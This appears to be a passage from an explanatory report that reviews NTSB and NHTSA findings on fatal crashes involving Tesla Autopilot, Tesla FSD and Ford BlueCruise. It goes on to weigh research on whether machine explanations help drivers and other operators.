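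A message that the lane lines were unclear could have prompted the driver to look up. In June 2018 Tesla added an alert to put hands on the wheel as soon as the car detects unusual lane lines. The NTSB did not know whether this alert would have prevented the crash.

A damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier also contributed to his death. Another car had crushed it 11 days earlier, and the state had not replaced it. The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

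### Delray Beach, 2019

The third crash, on March 1, 2019, resembled the one in Williston but developed much faster. A 50-year-old man was driving a Model 3 to work before dawn on a Florida highway with a 55 mph limit. About 12.3 seconds before impact, he set the cruise control to 69 mph, and 2.4 seconds later he turned on Autosteer. For the last 7.7 seconds, the car detected no hands on the wheel.

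A truck leaving a farm slowed at a stop sign but did not stop. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the truck started across the highway about four seconds before the crash, after another car had passed. The Tesla's cameras did not track the truck consistently, and its emergency braking required matching detections from the camera and radar, which it never received. Neither the car nor the driver braked, and the car went under the trailer.

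The NTSB again found that the driver had relied too much on the automation. The evidence for this is weaker than in the other two cases because he had turned on Autosteer less than ten seconds before the crash, and the car may not detect a light grip on the wheel. His wife had seen him use Autopilot and described him as vigilant. Still, he did nothing while a truck with its side lights on crossed in front of him.

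The NTSB wrote that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action, but evasive action might not have prevented a collision. A car traveling at 69 mph covers about 123 meters in four seconds. A driver who took 2.14 seconds to respond, the average for partial automation, and then braked hard at 7 m/s² would still have hit the trailer at about 27 mph. A crash at that speed would have been far easier to survive, and a driver who was watching the truck approach the stop sign might have braked sooner.

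### A warning timed to the wrong thing

In each crash, the car failed to recognize the hazard, so it could not warn the driver about it. The only automatic safeguard left was the check that the driver's hands were on the wheel, which ran on a timer regardless of the traffic.

| Crash | Time in which the danger developed | Time without hands before the first warning |
|---|---|---|
| Williston | Up to 10.4 s | 1 to 5 min, depending on conditions |
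| Mountain View | 5.9 s | 3 min |
| Delray Beach | About 4 s | About 25 s |

Tesla shortened the timer after the first two crashes, but it was still too long. Even a much shorter timer would not have shown whether drivers were paying attention, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe already followed a rule requiring a visual warning within 15 seconds, so it had the technology to shorten the timer in its American cars.

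Two of the cars were clearly outside the conditions Tesla designed Autopilot for. The highway in Delray Beach had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles, and according to the manual, Autopilot was for roads without cross traffic. The Mountain View crash is less clear, because Highway 101 was the right type of road, but Tesla warned drivers not to use Autosteer where lane markings were faded.

Tesla argued that limits on where Autosteer can operate do not apply to a Level 2 system because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The argument has some basis in SAE's definition of Level 2, but it did not fully persuade a Florida jury in the Benavides case in 2025. A driver can't easily tell which roads the software handles well. The software already used the type of road to set its maximum speed, and it could have used the same information to keep Autosteer off on unsuitable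 roads.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to restrict their systems to suitable conditions and to monitor drivers better. Five replied with plans the NTSB considered acceptable. Tesla never formally replied, but it changed its warnings.

### What the regulator found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), unlike the NTSB, can require a manufacturer to fix a defect. NHTSA reported that its first Autopilot investigation, prompted by the Williston crash, covered 43,781 cars. The agency closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect, because the systems had performed as designed. A later investigation, which began with crashes into parked emergency vehicles, examined whether the design itself kept drivers attentive.

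NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed this investigation on April 25, 2024, covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them, mostly because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. These also included 75 crashes with a test version of Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

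| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver turned off Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |

The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those. It was visible for less than two seconds in eight. Most drivers could therefore have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The figures don't show how often drivers miss hazards, since a crash database leaves out drivers who brake in time.

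The accidental shutoffs are examples of mode confusion among drivers. Turning the wheel firmly enough canceled Autosteer but left cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody was steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the driver's steering input. NHTSA also tested other manufacturers' systems, which paused when the driver steered and then resumed on their own.

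NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier because Autopilot could do a great deal but monitored the driver only weakly. The agency's closing summary described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

### Did the recall work?

Tesla had filed a recall in December 2023, before the investigation closed, for 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the Teslas in the United States with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update. Tesla said in the filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings.

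The update made attention warnings larger on some models and moved them higher on the screen. Cars began checking drivers more strictly just after activation and when approaching traffic lights or stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added a setting that let drivers turn on Autopilot with a single pull of the lever. With this setting, steering by hand switched off both Autosteer and cruise control, and the car slowed noticeably.

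NHTSA opened another investigation on the day it closed this one, to find out whether the remedy worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars across all three groups, with no reported injuries. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners of recalled cars had to turn on the single-pull setting, which addressed the accidental shutoffs, and could easily turn it off again.

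Nobody can tell from 20 crashes whether the remedy helped unless they know how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes a more informative test. The agency's engineers covered the driver-facing camera in an updated car and found no difference in when warnings began, compared with a car without the update. This suggests any earlier warnings depended on the camera. The update apparently did not make the steering-wheel check stricter, and all three drivers who died had either passed that check or crashed before it warned them.

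By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This shows that Tesla can update nearly all of them remotely, but not whether their drivers are paying more attention.

### Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also steers through intersections and responds to traffic lights, so drivers use it on city streets as well as highways. It is still a Level 2 system. NHTSA has been investigating two problems with it.

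Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies entirely on cameras, and its software is supposed to detect when sun glare, fog or dust has impaired them and alert the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating FSD in poor visibility in October 2024, after a Model Y using the system killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes an investigation or seeks a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the case covers 3,203,754 cars and nine incidents. CarComplaints' *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* shows that the cars include every current Tesla passenger model.

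In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the impairment or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In each crash, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The flight computers on the Qantas A330 similarly failed to recognize that their input was bad. Tesla updated the detection software after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects there were more such crashes, since gaps in Tesla's data made them hard to identify.

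Critics blame Tesla's 2021 decision to stop using radar, which works in fog and glare. Radar would probably have helped in some of these crashes, but it would not have been enough by itself. The car in Delray Beach had radar and still hit the truck because its software would not brake based on data from only one sensor.

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by August 12. One concerns an internal document whose title translates as "radar saves us", according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技 that relays Electrek's reporting. The agency also asked why Tesla changed the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound in 2024. A silent yellow message is easy to miss, especially for a driver facing the same glare as the camera.

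The other investigation concerns traffic violations. NHTSA opened it in October 2025 with 58 reported incidents in which cars using FSD had run red lights, entered lanes for oncoming traffic or committed other violations. It began as a preliminary evaluation, the stage before an engineering analysis, and covered about 2.88 million cars, according to 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese account from September.

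Even an attentive driver can find it hard to intervene in time when a car fails to slow for a red light. At 45 mph, or 20.1 meters per second, a car needs about 67 meters to stop with gentle braking at 3 m/s² and 29 meters with hard braking at 7 m/s². A driver who expects the car to brake gently has no reason to worry until it is 67 meters from the light. The driver then has 38 meters, or 1.9 seconds, to notice that the car is not slowing down and hit the brake. That is less than the average takeover time for partial automation.

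A driver could brake early at every light to allow more time, but would then be doing much of the driving that FSD is supposed to do. A display that showed "stopping for red light" well before the car began to brake would help more, because the driver could step in as soon as the message failed to appear.

### The names and the warnings

NHTSA criticized the name Autopilot for suggesting that the driver is not in control, and noted that competitors generally use words such as "assist" or "team". In its July 2026 requests, it asked Tesla about 15 marketing claims by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, that might imply more automation than the cars have. One defense of the name Autopilot is that an aircraft autopilot also needs a pilot to supervise it, but airline pilots train for that job, and most car buyers know autopilots only from films and conversation. The name "Full Self-Driving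 (Supervised)" is harder to defend because "Supervised" contradicts the rest of it.

It is unclear how much harm the names of Tesla's systems do. NHTSA said only that the name "Autopilot" may lead drivers to trust the system too much. The Mountain View crash is weak evidence that the name misleads drivers, because the driver had already seen Autopilot steer toward a barrier.

Tesla responds to such criticism by saying that it clearly tells drivers what to do. The manual for the Mountain View car contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits. Before drivers could enable Autosteer, they had to acknowledge that it did not make the car autonomous, and each time they used it, the display reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel. The Mountain View driver's wife remembered someone telling him this. At least one of the three drivers therefore knew the rule, but he did not follow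 it during a routine commute.

Camera monitoring is better because it checks the driver's behavior instead of relying on memory. Newer Teslas have a camera in the cabin, but in crashes up to August 2023, NHTSA found drivers who reacted late or not at all in cars with every generation of Tesla's hardware.

### Testing Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla also cites its own crash figures as evidence that Autopilot is safe. It reports that its cars travel farther per crash with Autopilot than without it. If the comparison were fair, it could outweigh much of the evidence from individual crashes, because a system can cause some deaths and still prevent more.

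According to NHTSA, Tesla's published crash rates typically cover crashes that set off an airbag or a similar explosive device, such as a seat belt tensioner. Only 18% of crashes reported to US police set off an airbag. Comparing a rate based on airbag crashes with the national rate for all police-reported crashes would therefore make an ordinary car look about 5.6 times (1/0.18) as safe as it is.

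Comparing Teslas using Autopilot with Teslas driven by hand avoids that error, since both rates count the same kind of crash. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. In a made-up example, Teslas have 0.1 airbag crashes per million miles on highways and 0.4 in cities, and Autopilot makes no difference on either. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 40% of manual miles are on highways, the overall rates are

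Autopilot: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.13

Manual: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.28

Autopilot appears more than twice as safe even though it has no effect. Weather can distort the comparison in the same way if drivers turn the system off in heavy rain.

Comparisons with the national average also involve different cars and drivers. Teslas are newer than the average American car, and they have automatic emergency braking, which prevents crashes whether or not Autopilot is on. Their owners may differ from other drivers in age, income and driving habits. Any of these differences could lead to a lower crash rate.

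The number of Autopilot crashes also depends on how long before impact the system can have been turned off for a crash to count. If a driver takes control two seconds before impact, Autopilot is off at the moment of the crash but may well have caused it. NHTSA's 2024 request to Tesla covered any crash in which the system had been on during the 30 seconds before impact. Tesla doesn't learn of every crash, because a car may have no cell signal or the impact may destroy its antenna. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot on for which Tesla had received no report from the car.

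None of this shows that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous. NHTSA counted 467 crashes but did not compare them with miles driven, so the figure is not a crash rate. Raw counts may also unfairly make Tesla look worse than its competitors, because its cars report many crashes automatically, while most competitors depend on customers to report them. The agency therefore examined how individual crashes had happened rather than relying on a simple comparison of crash rates.

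A fair test would compare the same kinds of crashes with Autopilot on and off, in the same models, on the same types of road, and with similar weather and drivers. In May 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for some of the data needed for this comparison, including the miles driven with and without Autopilot for each model, model year and hardware version. Those miles would still have to be split into highway and city driving to determine whether Autopilot or the type of road accounted for the difference in crash rates.

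## Two fatal crashes with Ford's hands-free driving

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to keep their Level 2 systems on suitable roads and monitor drivers better. Ford did not sell a Level 2 car then, but its later system, BlueCruise, does both. It drives hands-free only on highways that Ford has mapped and approved, at up to 80 mph, and a camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking. Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise still ran into stopped vehicles eight days apart in early 2024, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) reconstructs both crashes. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

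### San Antonio, February 24, 2024

A 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 at 9:48 p.m. when his Ford hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the center lane. The Ford was traveling at 74.7 mph on a road with a 70 mph limit. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was about four times Texas's legal limit for driving, but investigators could not determine why he had stopped.

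The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of the Ford in a car without cruise control saw the Honda and quickly changed lanes. The Ford's driver was following directions on his car's central screen to a charging station. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

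### Philadelphia, March 3, 2024

A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. At 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman in a Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

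The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19, above Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. A blood test also found cannabis. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and doing no more than 64 mph. She had switched to hands-free mode 86 seconds before the crash.

Her speed left little room to stop. Because of the road's curve and crest, a driver could see the Elantra clearly only from within about 160 meters. At 71 mph, a driver with the average response time of 2.14 seconds would have needed 140 meters to stop, even when braking hard. At 45 mph, the same driver would have needed 72 meters.

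Another car may also have blocked the view of the Elantra at first. It had just swerved around the stopped vehicles, and if it hid the Elantra for even one second, an attentive driver at 71 mph could not have stopped in time. The Ford saved only two seconds of the relevant data before impact, so the NTSB could not determine when the other car moved aside.

### Stopped vehicles above 65 mph

BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles when the Ford is traveling above 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the threshold at 62 mph, but the Ford was traveling well above either speed in both crashes.

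Ford designed the system this way to prevent false braking. Radar measures how fast objects approach, and a stopped car approaches at the same speed as an overpass or a road sign. At highway speed, the system has to react while the object is still far away, when these are hardest to tell apart. A car that brakes suddenly for an overpass may be hit from behind. Ford told the NTSB that it believed other manufacturers weighed this risk the same way.

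Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that can stop the car when cruise control does not, but it needs a high confidence rating from the combined radar and camera data. In Philadelphia, the sensors first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact. The confidence rating was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. Ford said it would not expect any system of that generation to reach the required rating for a stopped vehicle at night and at highway speed. Emergency braking was therefore least reliable in a situation that cruise control was designed to ignore.

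Ford left the 65 mph rule out of the owner's manual. The manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system and that emergency braking might work poorly at night. But it stated that emergency braking could detect vehicles, including stationary ones, up to the car's top speed. A careful reader could easily have concluded that the car would brake for a stopped vehicle at 75 mph.

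An owner could not have learned the rule from ordinary driving either. When traffic slows on a highway, the Ford slows with the car ahead, because its sensors were already tracking that car while it was moving. On slower roads, it may also brake for a car that was standing still when it came into view. An owner who sees this every week will naturally conclude that the Ford brakes for stopped cars.

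Only meeting a stopped vehicle at over 65 mph, with nothing in between, would correct this belief. That rarely happens, and a sensible driver will brake before finding out whether the Ford would have done so. Even a driver who waits may draw the wrong conclusion. The Ford may slow for one stopped car because its sensors detected the last moments of that car's motion, but not for another that looks the same through the windshield.

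Owners' complaints fit this account. NHTSA collected 2,004 non-crash reports about Fords with this type of cruise control, in which it found a pattern of owners saying that the system had not responded to a stopped or slow-moving vehicle. They often called this unexpected and said that they had to brake hard, so they had evidently thought their cars would brake. However, people who complain are not a representative sample, and the 65 mph rule does not explain the cases with slow-moving vehicles.

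### A fifth of a second

BlueCruise's driver monitoring system sorts the driver's gaze into zones and counts only the windshield as looking at the road. If the driver looks elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime, though the chime comes three seconds later if the driver is looking at the instruments. If the driver still does not look at the road, the warnings get stronger, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.

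At the San Antonio driver's speed, a car can travel 167 meters in the five seconds before the first warning. A hard stop from that speed takes about 80 meters, roughly half that distance.

The timer also resets as soon as the camera detects a forward look of at least 0.2 seconds. In theory, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2, seeing the road for 4% of the trip without ever getting a warning.

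The San Antonio driver behaved similarly but looked away for shorter periods. The NTSB recovered data on where he was looking in the last five seconds before the crash, and the distances below are calculated from the car's speed.

| Time before impact | Distance from the Honda | Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | 167 m | Central screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 s | 120 m | Road | 0.4 s |
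| 3.2 s | 107 m | Central screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 s | 53 m | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 s | 40 m | Central screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 s | 7 m | Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, and the system classed him as attentive the whole time. None of his looks at the screen exceeded two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends for in-car displays, but his looks at the road were too short to be of much use when he had no reason to expect a stopped car. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of driving scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed 57% of the hazards.

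By the first of those short looks, it was probably too late to stop. If he had recognized the Honda from 120 meters and responded in 2.14 seconds, he would still have hit it at about 47 mph, although he might have steered around it. Eight seconds before the crash, the car had sounded a chime because he had been looking away for at least five seconds, which means he was not watching the road when the Honda came into view. When the chime sounded, he was 267 meters from the Honda and needed about 151 meters to respond and stop. But the chime did not warn him of a stopped car ahead, and three seconds later he was looking at the screen again.

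Euro NCAP, a European program that rates new cars for safety, sets stricter criteria for cars that want its top rating:

| | BlueCruise in these two cars | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Longest look away before a warning | 5 s | 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after a total of 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone held at the top of the steering wheel | Counts as looking at the road | System must detect it |

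A three-second limit would have warned the San Antonio driver at least two seconds sooner, when he was more than 330 meters from the Honda. Counting his short looks away may not have helped. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but this includes all of a long look that set off a warning 29 seconds before the crash. Most of that look came before the 30 seconds began. Without that part, his confirmed looks away total only 10 to 13 seconds, so the European warning might have come just before impact.

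### A phone in the line of sight

The system also classified the Philadelphia driver as attentive, with high confidence, because she faced the windshield throughout the last five seconds before the crash. But the only image the camera saved, from two seconds before impact, shows her left hand around a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel.

In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested whether a phone in that position could make the system misread a driver's gaze. They put a test driver in a parked Mach-E, matched his position to hers and had him look at a phone, which he held first sideways and then upright. Both times, the system recorded that he was looking at the windshield. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel without a phone, it correctly recorded that he was looking away from the windshield.

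The phone stuck up above the steering wheel, between the driver's eyes and the windshield, where the camera could not see it. The camera could detect the direction of his gaze but not whether he was looking at the road or at something two feet from his face. Tesla's steering-wheel check had a similar weakness.

The test used one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman in the crash. It shows that the woman could have used a phone without getting a warning, but not whether she did. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not check for app use because they never got access to the phone.

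### How the NTSB divided the causes

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but it separates the probable cause of a crash from the factors that contributed to it.

| | Probable cause | Contributing factors |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | The driver failed to respond to the stationary vehicle because of distraction, likely from the navigation system. This stemmed from overreliance on hands-free automation and disengagement from driving. | The car's automation, including emergency braking, could not detect and respond to the Honda. The Honda was in the center lane, possibly because its driver was impaired. |
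| Philadelphia | The driver failed to respond to the stationary vehicles because of alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely from a phone. The distraction stemmed from overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. | The driver was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Ford had inadequately integrated its speed management with BlueCruise, which permitted excessive speed. |

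Both probable causes concern the driver. The NTSB names Ford only in the Philadelphia crash, and only over speed. Ford's cars have a feature that reads speed limits and adjusts the cruising speed, but BlueCruise works without it, and drivers can set the feature to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB inferred that the feature was off in Philadelphia because 72 mph is more than 20 mph over the work zone's limit of 45. This inference holds only if the camera had read the work zone signs. If the feature had instead relied on Ford's map, which still listed the old limit of 55 mph, it would have allowed 75 mph.

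Turning the feature on might not have prevented the crash. Even if it had read the signs correctly, it would have allowed 65 mph, and at that speed, according to NHTSA, cruise control would still not have responded to the stopped cars.

The NTSB's wording of the probable cause in San Antonio is generous to Ford. Ford had designed its cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for a stationary vehicle even when the sensors detected one. The wording refers instead to the car's inability to detect and respond, which sounds like a limit of the technology. The NTSB faulted Ford's driver monitoring in its list of findings but left it out of both probable causes.

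### Recommendations and responses

The NTSB issued six recommendations. It asked Ford to make the monitoring system in its new cars warn drivers about repeated short glances away from the road, detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and give warnings early enough to keep glances away short. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking, which drivers could turn off, active whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to allow less speeding.

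The NTSB said NHTSA should require similar monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, along with better crash data and automatic crash reports to manufacturers. In its sixth recommendation, it asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing these systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what the systems can do. In letters dated April 14, 2026, the NTSB asked all three recipients to respond within 90 days.

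None of the six recommendations would have Ford tell drivers about the 65 mph rule. The recommendations to Ford also cover only new vehicles, although NHTSA estimates that 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024 have BlueCruise. A sentence in the manual or a message on the screen would be a cheap way to tell their owners about the rule.

Ford spokesperson Whitney Pineda told WardsAuto that the NTSB's investigation had "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is largely true of the driving system, which behaved as Ford had designed it to. But the NTSB mostly criticized the design itself, which Pineda's statement does not address. NHTSA had closed its first Tesla investigation on grounds similar to Ford's.

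NHTSA began investigating BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in January 2025. By then it knew of two more nonfatal crashes in which Mach-Es with BlueCruise had hit something in their lane. It planned to study BlueCruise's limits in detecting stationary vehicles and whether drivers could respond when the car did not. The agency sent *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) to Ford that June. Ford (2025) answered in August and amended some answers in September. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case or sought a recall since then.

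A separate NHTSA rule may do more to prevent crashes into stopped vehicles. From September 2029, most new cars must be able to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, emergency braking must activate, but the rule does not require it to slow the car by any particular amount.

Braking could save lives even when it starts too late to prevent a crash. The NTSB calculated that a car going 74 mph would slow to about 39 mph before hitting a stopped vehicle if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, this reduction in speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

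### Were the drivers simply drunk and distracted?

A reader could reasonably object that these crashes had little to do with anything Ford failed to explain. One driver was drunk and speeding, the other was reading a screen, and drivers don't need to understand cruise control to know they should brake for a stopped car.

This is mostly right about the Philadelphia crash. Drunk drivers hit stopped cars without any automation, and a driver who ignored a series of 45 mph signs would probably have ignored a message about cruise control too. Better monitoring might have helped if she was looking at a phone, but a better explanation probably would not have.

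The objection is weaker for the San Antonio crash. Police saw no sign that the driver was intoxicated, although nobody tested his blood. He was using the car's navigation screen, and he may have thought a few quick looks were safe because he expected the car to brake for anything in front of it. The NTSB attributes his distraction to overreliance on the automation, which suggests that his beliefs about the car mattered.

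Yet the NTSB also concluded that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash. It had no information about how well the Philadelphia driver knew BlueCruise. It noted that the San Antonio driver had bought the car new, driven more than 11,000 miles and shown knowledge of the system when he spoke to Ford. This is good evidence that he could operate BlueCruise, but weak evidence that he knew about the 65 mph rule. The rule was not in the manual, and he probably would not have learned it from driving the car.

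Knowing that the car won't slow for stationary vehicles might not have saved him. The driver who died at Mountain View knew where his Tesla steered wrongly and still did not look up. Drivers would soon stop noticing a permanent notice about the limitation. A warning about the Honda itself would have been much more useful, but the Ford, like the Teslas that crashed, had not recognized the hazard.

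Ford could instead limit hands-free driving to speeds at which cruise control responds to stationary vehicles. Drivers who expected the car to slow for a stopped vehicle would then be right more often, although the sensors could still miss one. Many owners would dislike a hands-free system that stopped working at 60 mph on a 70 mph highway. They could still drive faster by steering themselves, which would give them more reason to watch the road.

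## Whether explanations help the operator

The captain at Melbourne and the engineers at NATS would probably have done better with a clearer explanation. Researchers have tested several kinds of explanation on drivers, pilots, air traffic controllers and people checking drone alerts. Some helped, but others also made people more willing to accept the machine's mistakes.

### Three levels of transparency

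*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, sorts the information a system can give its operator into three levels. These are unrelated to SAE's levels of driving automation. Level 1 is what the system is doing, including its goal and proposed action. Level 2 is why, meaning its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 is its forecast of what will happen next, including how likely the system is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is.

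Suppose a car driving itself through a town at 45 mph suddenly brakes hard. A complete spoken explanation might run as follows, at an ordinary rate of 150 words a minute:

| Level | Message | Time to speak |
|---|---|---|
| 1, what | "Braking hard to a stop." | 2 s |
| 2, why | "Pedestrian stepping out from behind the van, and no room to steer around." | 5 s |
| 3, what next and how surely | "Will stop three meters short, ninety percent sure. Car behind may hit us." | 5 s |

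The whole message takes about 12 seconds to hear, but a hard stop from 45 mph takes about three. The car would have been stopped for about nine seconds by the time the message ended.

A designer therefore has to leave something out, and the best choice depends on what the operator already knows. Chen and colleagues suggest that Levels 1 and 3 may be enough when time is short, because the operator can judge the proposed action by its expected result. That seems wrong for this driver, who can already feel the car braking. The word "pedestrian" is more useful, because the driver can look for one and press the accelerator if the road is empty. A remote assistant who can't feel the car slow down may need Level 1 most.

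Chen and colleagues expected that showing operators more information would increase their workload. In later research on the three levels, workload did not increase significantly, according to slides the National Academies published in 2021. Operators performed significantly better with more transparency and tended to trust the system more, although information about uncertainty did not affect trust consistently.

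More trust isn't necessarily an improvement. Chen and colleagues point out that a transparent display should make people trust an unreliable system less, as calibrated trust requires. An experiment that measures only trust therefore cannot establish whether an explanation helped.

### What to tell a driver, and when

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on the content of these messages. Sixty-four Stanford students drove manually in a simulator for about half an hour, but the car braked automatically for sudden hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking" (how), another heard "Obstacle ahead" (why), and a third heard both in one sentence. A control group heard nothing.

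Students who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst, running over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both parts. Koo and colleagues suggest that the bare announcement made drivers passive, as if the car had taken responsibility for everything, including the steering. But the longer message made drivers more anxious.

In Koo and colleagues' study, adding the reason to "Car is braking" greatly reduced road-edge excursions, but "Obstacle ahead" by itself made no difference compared with no message. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that giving the reason led to better driving. Excursions were also the only one of six driving measures, which included collisions, to show a significant effect. If the messages had no effect, six independent measures would still produce at least one result this strong about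 6% of the time.

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) studied the timing of explanations. Each of the 32 participants took four simulated drives in a highly automated car that did unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing lanes or pulling over for a police car. On one drive, the car gave no explanation. On the other three, it gave an explanation seven seconds before acting, gave one within a second afterward, or gave its reason and asked for permission.

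Participants trusted the car most when it explained an action before taking it. Explaining afterward was no better for trust than not explaining, and neither timing significantly changed anxiety or mental workload. Asking permission did not raise trust ratings either, and participants thought the car that asked was less intelligent than the one that only announced its plans.

These results provide little evidence about safety, because the car never failed and nobody had to take over. The drives also used different events. The early explanations covered events such as a traffic jam on the route, while one of the late ones followed an abrupt encounter with a stopped truck, which may account for some of the difference in trust.

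A car at 70 mph travels 219 meters in seven seconds. It can give that much notice of a planned exit or a reroute, but not of a swerve around something it has only just detected. The more urgent an action is, the less likely it is that the system can explain it beforehand.

### Showing what the car has missed

The car correctly identified the hazard in both of these experiments, but the cars in the fatal Tesla and Ford crashes did not, at least not in time to announce anything. To address this problem, *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated car that continuously projected its view of the road onto the windshield, instead of issuing a message when something went wrong, so that drivers could notice what was missing from the projection.

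There were four groups of 12 drivers. One group saw colored boxes around every object the car had detected, one saw a green line showing the path the car planned to take over the next three to five seconds, one saw both, and one saw neither. Every driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle. No alarm sounded, and the only clue on the windshield was a missing box or a green line running straight through the hazard.

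Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.6 points higher than drivers with no display, on a scale where the average rating was 5.2. They also reported better awareness than drivers who saw both the boxes and the line, perhaps because the combined display was too cluttered.

The green line mainly affected trust. Compared with no display, it raised trust ratings by about 16 points, and the combination raised them by about 21; the average rating was 46. The car had failed in all six test events, so the increase is a reason for concern, though Wang and colleagues present it as an advantage.

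Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the events analyzed, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on their success. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect effect, in which the displays were associated with higher awareness, and higher awareness with more successful takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended, so someone who had just avoided a pedestrian might well remember having been more alert than someone who had just hit one.

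The boxes are still promising because they can expose an error without the software having to detect it, but they work only for a driver who is looking through the windshield. The San Antonio driver was reading the central screen and missed the Honda, so he would probably have missed the absence of a box around it too.

### Hawk, Falcon and the wrong aircraft

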